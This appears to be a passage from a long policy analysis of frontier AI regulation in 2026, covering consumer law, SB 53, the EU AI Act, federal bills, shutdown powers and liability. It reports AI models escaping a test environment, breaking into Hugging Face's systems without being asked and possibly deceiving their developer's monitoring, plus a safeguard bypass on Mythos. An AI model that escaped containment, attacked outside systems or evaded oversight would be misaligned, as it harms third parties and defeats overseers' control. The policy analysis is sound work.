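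The FTC's main power is to act against unfair or deceptive practices, and deception is easier to apply to AI safety. If a company tells customers that it tests every model for dangerous abilities and then skips the tests, the FTC can act against it for misleading them. This gives some legal force to voluntary commitments, though a company can avoid the risk of FTC action by promising less.

On the day of the subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, accusing it of misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Consumer law is well suited to a case like this, which involves a company's claims to its own customers, but much less suited to the most serious dangers of frontier models.

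To bring an unfairness case, the FTC must show that a practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid. In 2024 it issued an order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, partly because other people, not Rytr, would be using the tool to deceive. The FTC cancelled the order in 2025, after he became chairman. By the same reasoning, the FTC would find it hard to penalise a developer on the grounds that a criminal might use its model to build a weapon.

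If an unreleased model escapes from a company's test environment, or a thief copies its weights, the people harmed may not be consumers of the company's products.

Trump's June order relies on existing hacking laws, but the main federal one applies to people who "intentionally" access a computer without permission. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that hacking laws are poorly equipped to deal with AI agents. Prosecutors can charge a criminal who sends an agent into a hospital's network, but they may have nobody to charge if the agent breaks in without its operators intending it.

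Enforcing an old law can also be slow. Claims Journal (2025) reported in September that the FTC had been investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT since 2023. In that time, the EU agreed its rules for general-purpose models and applied them to companies.

### Rules based on mistaken assumptions

Even where the law has gaps, a government can fill them with the wrong rule. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of encryption software, which scrambles messages so only the intended recipient can read them. The US government restricted exports of it because it thought criminals would use the software to hide from the police. It also proposed "backdoors" that would let officials read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and later officials rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

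Kapoor and Narayanan don't oppose every rule. They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it does any of the following:

1. It restricts people because of harms that haven't happened yet.
2. It burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm.
3. It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through emergency powers.

The more of these features a measure has, the stronger they think the case for it must be. An executive order that required companies to get a licence for every new model would have all three. California's law went through the legislature and doesn't stop anyone from releasing a model, so by these criteria it should need a much weaker justification.

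Those who favor waiting also expect licensing to spread. Rivals can match a frontier model within months, so a government trying to keep a dangerous ability from criminals would soon have to restrict downloadable models too. It might then want to approve every release, and it could later apply the same rules to the next powerful technology.

Koonin objects to making safety tests a condition of release. He thinks models have too many uses and change too quickly for such tests to work well, and he warns that even paperwork rules can turn into "compliance theater".

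Compute thresholds become outdated, which gives this worry some support. But the encryption example supports Kapoor and Narayanan's argument less than it seems to, because the government eventually corrected its mistake. How much a mistaken rule matters depends on how much harm it does, how long it lasts, and what might have happened without it.

### When a year's delay pays

Economists use the term option value for what someone gains by keeping a choice open until better information arrives. An example with invented numbers shows when option value makes waiting worthwhile.

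Suppose a rule would cost 2 units and halve a harm of 100 units. There is a one-in-two chance that the rule will prove unneeded, and the government will find out within a year. If it acts now, the expected waste is 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit. If it waits, it avoids this waste but leaves the public unprotected for a year.

Officials put the chance of the harm during that year at 1%, after allowing for the possibility that the danger isn't real. Acting a year earlier then saves 0.5 (0.01 × 100 × 0.5), which is less than 1, so waiting is better. At 5%, acting earlier saves 2.5 and is better. The two choices are equally good at 2%.

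The result depends heavily on the assumption that the government will learn the answer within the year. If there is only a 40% chance of that, waiting saves 0.4 on average instead of 1, and acting is better even when the chance of harm is 1%. Because of the evidence dilemma, this is a serious problem for the case for waiting.

The example so far assumes that people can recover from the harm. If the harm is irreversible, the losses continue year after year and might total 1,000. At a yearly chance of 1%, acting earlier would prevent an expected loss of 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 5, so it is clearly the better choice. The government also can't rely on learning from the first disaster and regulating afterwards.

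Rules can also be hard to undo. If companies and officials build their work around a mistaken rule and no legislature ever repeals it, its total cost might be 20 instead of 2, and the expected waste would rise to 10.

| What is permanent? | Expected waste | Size of harm | Yearly chance of harm above which acting wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 100 | 2% |
| The harm | 1 | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| The rule | 10 | 100 | 20% |
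| Both | 10 | 1,000 | 2% |

When both mistakes are permanent, the answer is the same as when neither is. Much of the disagreement about waiting is therefore about which mistake a government could correct more easily. Most mistaken rules on frontier models seem easier to correct than a disaster. Legislatures do repeal bad laws, if slowly, whereas deaths from an engineered disease are permanent. The strongest exception would be a limit on development that let an authoritarian country take a permanent lead. That possibility matters a great deal to Koonin, who wants the United States to stay at the frontier.

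His argument doesn't depend on option value, however. He thinks global limits on development would fail whenever governments tried them, even after a year of better evidence about the danger. But he hopes that research into how models work internally will eventually make oversight easier.

### Compliance costs and small companies

Some of the cost of obeying a rule is the same for every company. Suppose each developer has to spend $1 million a year on lawyers and testing. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $1 billion a year, but 10% for one that takes in $10 million. The small company may leave the market, and the large one then has less competition.

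Ferguson seems to have something like this in mind. He said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, though he stressed that this was his personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

This is a good objection to some rules. A licence for every capable model would be hard on university laboratories and small developers, especially those that let anyone download their models. But California and New York avoid most of the problem by applying many of their requirements only to large developers. Relying on existing law also burdens small companies, since a start-up would find it much harder than Anthropic to answer a 50-page subpoena.

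### Resilience instead of limits

Kapoor and Narayanan would prefer governments to protect what an attacker might target. They define resilience as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm.

Their main precedent is computer security. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. Defenders succeeded by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and getting fixes to users faster. They also used automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of strange inputs until one makes it fail. These tools could find far more flaws than people could. Attackers could download them too, but defenders had the advantage of deeper access to their own systems.

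They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Someone who gets good advice from a model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. A government can have orders for synthetic DNA screened and track dangerous materials. To find gaps in these checks, it can ask trusted experts to try to make something dangerous with AI's help. These measures work whether an attacker used a frontier model, a downloaded one or a textbook.

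Limits on frontier developers may delay the spread of dangerous abilities only briefly. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that widely available models are at most a few months behind frontier models, and the UK's AI Security Institute found a similar gap in hacking ability. If a dangerous ability will soon be widely available anyway, hospitals and power grids need protection from it with or without such limits.

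But a few months can be valuable if software companies use them to fix flaws before attackers have the same model, so limits and resilience can work together. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that this time can be valuable, which is why they see a possible benefit in voluntary testing before release.

Their essay replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argued in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI is not a normal technology. As they summarise him, Thompson thinks that new abilities can surprise even a model's developers and that AI could quickly become dangerous in many areas. This is a strong objection, because it is hard to prepare for a danger that nobody has thought of. They answer that Thompson doesn't specify which restrictions he wants or where those restrictions would stop. This is a fair complaint, but it doesn't make unforeseen dangers any easier to prepare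 for.

Their essay also concentrates on misuse. Well-defended networks would help against a runaway AI agent too, but a government won't learn from screening DNA orders that a company is losing control of a model in its own data centre.

The biggest weakness of this view is that governments have done little to build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the US record as underwhelming and point out that resilience requires new laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies. A government that hasn't paid for these defences can't use them as a reason not to regulate the models.

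None of these three academics thinks governments should leave developers alone. Koonin wants to require frontier companies in the United States to keep detailed records of their models' abilities, safety tests and incidents. A government body would see the records in confidence and could order a company to fix problems before they became crises. Neither federal law nor California's goes that far. Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency, audits and legal protection for safety research as areas where people on both sides agree, but they had seen no concrete federal action. Their arguments justify waiting on licences and global limits much better than they justify having no federal duties at all.

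### How they interpret the events of 2026

Trump has mostly rejected the warnings. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, he said that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". By then a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, so at least one of the dangers was already real. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no details. He also said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026).

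Ferguson accepts that the incidents were serious but treats them as possible violations of existing laws. This is a real change from his earlier argument for giving the industry space to realise its potential. He has also agreed with other officials that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems. That position is hard to reconcile with his opposition to new laws, because consumer protection law doesn't require developers to show a regulator that a model is safe before releasing it.

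Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their emphasis more than their conclusion. In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the normal-technology view holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take recursive self-improvement seriously and expect models to keep improving quickly. But they see a growing gap between models' rapid progress on tasks with easily checked answers and their progress on open-ended work. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, frontier agents wrote papers that expert reviewers firmly rejected.

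This distinction matters for METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup, which covered only well-specified tasks. The estimate still isn't reassuring, because AI can speed up research considerably by doing the well-specified parts while people do the rest. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with better models, so their result may not hold for long.

If recursive self-improvement would end the case for waiting, somebody outside the companies needs warning before it happens. Kapoor and colleagues are founding a research organisation partly to provide that warning, but the first signs would probably appear in unreleased models and unpublished research. A government that wanted to wait for those signs would therefore first have to require companies to report them.

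## Do the rules address the dangers they name?

Some laws already require companies to report incidents to the government, but what they must report depends on how the law defines an incident. The importance of that definition became clear in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. The models acted autonomously, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

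The breach combined several dangers that lawmakers had already named. During testing, the models attacked another company's computers without supervision and evaded their developer's control. But there is no public sign that the breach injured anyone or came near the $1 billion in damage that California's law uses to define a catastrophe.

A rule can reduce the danger it names only if it applies when the danger arises, which may be long before a model is released. It must also rely on knowledge that somebody has. Somebody must be able to check whether companies obey it, and the penalty must matter to a company of OpenAI's size.

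### Safety plans and incident reports

When a developer publishes a safety plan, outsiders can see what precautions it has promised, and a legal duty to follow the plan makes it harder for the developer to drop them quietly. Incident reports let officials warn other possible victims and notice when several companies have the same problem. Neither measure requires much new science, because a developer mostly has to describe what it does and what has already happened.

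On paper, California's SB 53 covers internal use fairly well. A large developer's plan must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of its assessments of those risks. According to the codified text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, incident reports must state whether the incident was associated with internal use.

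But developers don't have to report most of the accidents that could happen during internal use. The law counts only four events as critical safety incidents:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
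4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

The Hugging Face breach probably wasn't any of the first three events. The law's definition of catastrophic risk, also on Counsel Stack, covers unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control, but only where a single incident could cause harm on a catastrophic scale. The breach could have been the fourth event, since the models may have deceived OpenAI's monitoring as they escaped. Without evidence of such deception, California law seems not to have required OpenAI to disclose the escape.

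OpenAI still had to follow its published plan. If OpenAI promised in the plan to keep test models away from the internet and staff failed to do so, the Attorney General could seek a penalty. But a company that follows a weak plan hasn't broken the law, and SB 53 doesn't require an outsider to check. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small for a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, which takes in that much in under half an hour.

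Reports can also arrive too late to help. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. California might therefore not learn of an escape until 15 days after a company discovers it, and another developer could run the same kind of test in the meantime.

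New York originally had a broader definition too. The 2025 bill text from the New York State Senate counted a model's autonomous behaviour as a safety incident if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The Hugging Face breach would arguably have qualified. The legislature has since rewritten the act to follow California's closely, so the final version may share California's gap. In any case, it wasn't in force in July. (Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).)

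A small change in wording would fix the Californian definition. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, lists nearly the same four events, but under its July text, theft of weights and loss of control count even if nobody is hurt (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post by a non-lawyer, takes this to include any model that breaks out of its test environment. That seems the natural reading, and it would make the Hugging Face breach reportable.

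However, a duty to report an escape doesn't oblige anyone to prevent it. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was seeking additional language on containment because of the breach, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

### The EU's duty to assess and reduce risk

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the maker of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to test the model, including by deliberately attacking it, and to reduce the risks found. The maker must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A developer with weak precautions can comply with California's law by following them, but it could still be in breach of Article 55.

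The EU's Code of Practice fills in the details, and companies can sign and follow it to show that they comply. Signatories must study four risks for every such model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of large numbers of people. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. OpenAI signed the code in 2025.

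On this description, OpenAI apparently had to tell the AI Office about Hugging Face within days. But Article 2(8) of the act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. The act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

The answer therefore depends on whether the two models were already on the market. If they weren't, on a plain reading Article 55 didn't apply to them. If one was, its maker had the full set of duties for that model, and Article 55 expressly includes risks from development.

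Article 2(8) has an exception that keeps "testing in real world conditions" within the act. This exception is hard to apply to a model that breaks into real computers by accident, because the act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, meant to gather reliable data.

The rules therefore do have a gap, at the stage when a developer knows least about its model. The exclusion sensibly spares universities and start-ups from paperwork on models they may never release, but that reason is much weaker for a frontier developer testing a model's hacking ability. The EU could keep the exclusion for everyone else and require the largest developers to report any escape that happens once training has begun.

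Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company's blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, Gao reports. His complaint doesn't show that OpenAI broke the law, because the exclusion may have applied. It does show that the AI Office, which has some of the strongest legal powers over frontier developers, had no reliable way of hearing about an accident in testing. (It couldn't have fined anyone in July anyway, since its enforcement powers began on 2 August.)

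### Federal law and the November proposals

Federal law required even less. No statute made OpenAI contain its models or report the escape, and the June executive order relied on voluntary cooperation. The main federal hacking law probably didn't help either, because it depends on intent. Data breach laws might have applied if the models had reached personal data, but the duties under those laws fall on the victim, which was Hugging Face.

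If Congress orders companies to report "critical" incidents but leaves the definition for later, the law may have little effect for years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of what companies must report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

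By November 2026 several politicians had proposed stronger rules. The most detailed state proposals are in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that Governor Newsom commissioned from California officials and outside experts. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the report's recommendations. It also refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, so by its account the Hugging Face breach was not an isolated case.

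The table includes the July text of the FRONTIER Act and the federal proposals that Kornbluh describes, with a judgement of what each might have changed in the Hugging Face case.

| Proposal | What it would add | What it might have changed in July |
|---|---|---|
| California's *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | State standards, continuous outside oversight, verified containment plans, shutdown orders, power to cap recursive self-improvement | An outsider would have checked the containment beforehand |
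| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Reports of loss of control without injury, licensed verifiers, emergency suspension | OpenAI would have had to report the escape |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside testing, emergency powers, liability | OpenAI would probably have had to report the escape |
| Lieu-Moran bill (Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran) | A working off switch for the most powerful models | Staff could have stopped the models faster, once they noticed |
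| Casar-Sanders bill | A ban on recursive self-improvement | Nothing, unless the models were building successors |
| Senator Kelly's framework | Official hazard levels, with safeguards for each | Stronger containment, if the models were at a high level |

The SAFE AI Act was still an outline in November, and its sponsors were asking experts for comments before writing the legal text. In Kornbluh's summary, testers assigned by the government would check a model before its release or broad internal use. This goes much further than a rule that applies only at release. But a company might test a new model's hacking ability before using the model broadly, so an accident like the one in July could still happen before any outsider had checked it. California's recommendations would avoid this problem by requiring independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

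Senator Mark Kelly's framework borrows from biology laboratories, where a more dangerous germ requires a more secure room. The US standards agency NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set hazard levels for AI, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would have six months to publish the levels and the safeguards for each. Unlike a laboratory, which can usually identify a germ before choosing a room for it, a developer may not know how dangerous a model is until after testing it. Developers would have to treat an untested model as hazardous until they had evidence that it wasn't.

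The federal bills also differ on what they would leave to the states. Representative Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The July FRONTIER Act would instead override new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. The bill would improve on California's definition of an incident but might prevent the state from adopting several of its own experts' recommendations.

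### Independent verification

Newsom had recently signed two laws on outside checks. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. These laws help create a profession of auditors, but his advisers now recommend making outside oversight mandatory for AI companies.

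SB 53's main weakness is that a developer might not follow its own plan, which a verifier can catch. Much of this work needs no new science. To check a test environment, a verifier can try to reach the internet from inside it, see whether the logs record the attempt, and time how long staff take to respond. A very capable model might still find a flaw that the verifier missed, but this check would catch carelessness.

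Judging the model itself is harder. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating recursive self-improvement, loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons. The institute was criticising a proposed framework under which the government's AI testing centre would develop these methods later, with the companies whose models it would test. An auditor could then assess a company against a standard the company had helped write.

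The FRONTIER Act's standard would be hard to apply consistently. Verifiers would ask whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, according to the sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits but might cause a $5 trillion disaster. It passes if the chance of disaster is 1%, because the expected harm is $50 billion, but fails if the chance is 3%, which raises the expected harm to $150 billion. Nobody can currently estimate that chance precisely enough to distinguish 1% from 3%, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions.

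Verifiers may also not be entirely honest. If a developer chooses and pays its own verifier, a strict one may lose the contract to a more lenient one. The FRONTIER Act would address this by having a new under secretary in the Commerce Department license and oversee verifiers. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that the bill requires yearly reports, either to or by Congress's watchdog agency, on whether auditors remain independent of the companies. The SAFE AI Act's approach looks stronger because the government would assign the testers, so a company couldn't pick a lenient one.

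### Shutdown powers

A shutdown rule can require a company to be able to stop its model, or let officials order it to do so. The Lieu-Moran bill, as Kornbluh describes it, would require the biggest companies to have a working off switch. California's experts would make companies prove that their switch works, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or deployment.

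An off switch is most useful while a model runs on its developer's own computers. A company can practise by cutting off every running copy and measuring how long it takes. But if a thief has copied the weights, or the developer has let people download them, the switch won't stop those copies. Nor would it stop an agent that had copied itself to rented computers.

Someone also has to notice that a shutdown is needed. Suppose a company can stop a model within ten minutes but takes two days to discover that it has escaped. If the model needs three hours to break into another company's network, it will have finished by then. Monitoring is therefore at least as important as the ability to shut a model down, but the UK's AI Security Institute has found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

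The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has a high threshold, much like the one in Anthropic's draft bill. The Secretary could act against an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines by figures close to California's, according to the tracking service PolicyRisk. Officials would probably have struggled to justify a suspension after the Hugging Face breach without evidence that something much worse was about to happen. A narrower power to pause a particular test for a few days could have a lower threshold, since a mistaken order would do much less harm.

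The penalties in that bill are at least substantial. PolicyRisk lists civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, or $300 million over 30 days, for disobeying an emergency order. Wilful violations could also bring up to ten years in prison.

### Limits on recursive self-improvement

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders propose banning recursive self-improvement. California's experts would give the state power to cap it, which could allow some of it under supervision. Either rule would address a danger that existing laws barely mention. Some limit also has support within the industry. According to Kornbluh, Meta's chief AI officer has written that it is hard to imagine people keeping control over a fully unconstrained version.

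The main difficulty is deciding what to forbid. Newsom's office describes recursive self-improvement as a situation in which a model can design its own successor without human input. A ban with that wording would let a company have AI do nearly all the research, as long as one employee approved each step. A stricter ban on AI contributing to its successors would also prohibit ordinary work, such as using a model to find bugs in training software.

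A cap would be easier to enforce if it limited something measurable, such as the share of a company's computing power that goes to research run by AI agents. An inspector could check that share against the company's records. The company might still relabel some of its research as product development. Officials would also have to revise the cap often, because better methods would let agents do more with the same share.

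All of this work happens inside companies, so a cap that applied only when a company released a model would not address the danger. Inspectors couldn't enforce any such cap without access to unreleased models and internal records. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that outsiders can learn a good deal with that access, but that their estimates can still be uncertain.

### Liability

Liability makes companies pay for harm, which gives them a reason to prevent it. Kornbluh reports that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for reasonably foreseeable injuries, with steeper penalties for wilful violations. This could cover harm from a developer's internal use of a model, since people can be injured whether or not the model is on sale.

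Liability also requires less advance knowledge than a detailed safety standard. A legislature doesn't have to choose the right precautions, because a court can ask afterwards whether the company acted reasonably. Victims and their lawyers do much of the checking, and they can demand internal documents. The requirement that harm be foreseeable used to be a serious obstacle when models behaved in ways nobody had seen before. After July 2026, a developer would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen a model escaping from a test.

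But liability works badly when the harm is larger than the company can pay for. Suppose a $200 million precaution would remove a 1% chance of $50 billion in damage. The expected damage is $500 million, so the precaution is worth taking. A company worth only $10 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $100 million, and it has a financial reason to skip the precaution. Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so the largest developers could pay for this accident, but even they couldn't pay for a pandemic. Compulsory insurance might help smaller developers, though insurers would also need to estimate the risk.

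Kelly's framework has a narrower rule that would hold companies liable for the results if they knowingly hid serious risks. But this could reward ignorance, because a company that never investigates a risk can't knowingly hide it. The rule would therefore work much better alongside a duty to test.

### Rules against dangers

The table shows whether each type of rule addresses the dangers lawmakers have named. Internal use is relevant to all of these dangers, so the table includes it only where a rule's treatment of it matters.

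| Rule | Misuse | Loss of control | Theft of weights | AI speeding up its own development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans and incident reports (California, New York) | Partly: plans cover it, but don't have to meet a state standard | Partly: California's plans cover internal use, but many escapes aren't reportable | Partly: California requires a report only after death or injury | Indirectly, through summaries of internal risk |
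| EU risk assessment and mitigation | Yes, for released models | Yes for released models, doubtful during testing before release | Yes, for released models | Barely: the preamble mentions it |
| Independent verification | Can find dangerous abilities, but can't rule them out | Can check containment | Can check security | Only with access to internal research |
| Shutdown powers | Yes, while the developer controls the model | Yes, if somebody notices in time | No, once the thief has a copy | Could halt a project |
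| Limits on recursive self-improvement | No | Indirectly | No | Yes, if officials can define and measure it |
| Liability | Partly: a court may blame the criminal instead | Yes, up to what the company can pay | Partly, if security was careless | Little, until it causes an injury |

No single rule covers every danger, and some of the strongest provisions are in rules that nobody has enacted. But lawmakers have already given theft a lot of attention. Nearly all the state and international frameworks that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares require developers to protect model weights from unauthorised access. This is sensible, because companies know how to improve computer security even when they can't predict what a model will do.

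### Do rules usually miss their targets?

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), a group of lawyers and computer scientists, think this kind of mismatch is normal. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, they argue that disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing rules often don't do what their supporters want. They call it regulatory mismatch when companies could obey a rule without reducing the harm much, and value conflict when a rule serves one goal at the expense of another.

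They find practical problems with all four kinds of rule. Disclosure rules can require information that nobody can collect, and an agency needs experts to verify what it receives. Registration criteria may not track risk. Compute thresholds, for example, become outdated. Licensing needs a safety standard that makes sense for every use of a model, and it may protect established companies from competition. Audits can work, but they are expensive and require independent auditors.

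Guha and colleagues' main example of mismatch is biological weapons. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that chatbots had given information about causing a pandemic to students with no scientific training. Guha's team found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. If a model adds little to what a library offers, restricting it won't prevent many attacks, and governments might do better to control laboratories and the suppliers of materials. Guha's team also recalls that people panicked about amateur biologists in 2010, but the predicted disasters didn't happen.

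This example is out of date. By 2025 several developers couldn't rule out that their new models would help a novice build a biological weapon. According to Kornbluh, the US Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that investigators posing as attackers had obtained workable plans for a bombing and an attack on the power grid from four leading chatbots. This finding doesn't show how much the chatbots added to other sources, which is the comparison Guha and colleagues want. But models are now much more capable than the ones they examined, so their 2023 comparison can't settle the question now.

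Their test is still a good one, and California's law partly applies it. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people could find in substantially similar form without an AI model, so a developer doesn't have to treat every chemistry answer as a weapons risk. But the law leaves much of the comparison with other sources to the developer.

The Hugging Face breach supports the argument about mismatch, but in a way that wasn't emphasised in the argument itself. The worry there is that disclosure rules will demand information that is impossible to provide. California's law had the opposite problem, because it didn't clearly require information that OpenAI already had and could have sent in a short email. Fixing this would take a better definition rather than better science.

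Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a short version of Guha and colleagues' argument, still recommends outside audits under government supervision and reports of harmful events. These let officials check companies' claims and learn about risks without a huge increase in staff. The FRONTIER and SAFE AI Acts include both. Guha and colleagues also warn against creating a single powerful AI agency, but some proposals would create one, including Kansas Senator-elect Adam Hamilton's proposal for a body modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

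Conflicts between values are harder to fix by rewording a rule. A completely sealed test environment makes a model less likely to escape, but the developer may learn less about what the model could do to a real network. The UK's AI Security Institute gave its agents internet access for this reason, and some then acted against real people. A containment rule would have to allow realistic tests while requiring developers to protect everyone else, perhaps by having an outsider approve the safeguards before a model gets any internet access.

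## How governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026

In 2026 governments received much of the evidence that earlier debates had lacked. In April Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. In July OpenAI confirmed the Hugging Face breach, and other companies soon disclosed accidents of their own. Each of the five accounts of the delay leads one to expect a different reaction:

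- If law is too slow for the technology, even worried governments will need a year or more to make rules, and the models will have moved on by then.
- If governments know too little, they will act soon after they learn something, and their measures will match what they have learned.
- If no government wants to move first, each will avoid slowing its own companies unless its rivals accept the same limits.
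- If companies block rules, bills will exist but will stall or lose the parts that companies dislike.
- If waiting is reasoned restraint, governments will rely on existing law, keep any restriction narrow, and write new law only where the old law fails.

### The June order

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, traces the June executive order to the Mythos announcement. Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May with technology executives present. He cancelled the signing because he disliked the text, and told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China, according to Newsday. He signed a revised version on 2 June without a ceremony.

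The revision shortened the government's early access to new models. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft would have given agencies up to 90 days with a model before its developer released it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days. The signed order allows up to 30.

The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework by 1 August. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model", and could work with officials to choose which trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, would get early access. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model and relies on existing budgets.

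Some of the order's tasks resemble those in President Biden's order of October 2023, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Part of the delay in Washington therefore came from the change of president and had little to do with how fast governments can make law.

### The withdrawal of two models

On 12 June, 50 days before the voluntary framework's deadline, the Commerce Department used compulsory powers instead. Anthropic received a letter that barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5 unless the company had a licence. (Fable is the version of Mythos for the general public, with more safeguards.) The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both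 models for everyone.

The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally stop companies from sending sensitive goods or technical knowledge abroad. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds for the department's letter. A 2018 statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets officials inform a company by letter that particular exports need a licence if a foreign military intelligence service might obtain them. Such a letter binds only the company that receives it.

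The letter followed a warning from another American company, which told officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. As far as Anthropic knew, the technique was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It had exposed a few minor, known flaws, which Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government didn't publish its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which side was right.

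On 26 June the department let a group of American organisations use Mythos again, and four days later it ended the controls, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Customers regained access to both models on 1 July. In return, as DW reports, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed.

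Anthropic also promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The June order had invited companies to do this voluntarily.

On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, without needing a letter. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider release. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it did not believe such a process should become "the long-term default".

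### The September accord

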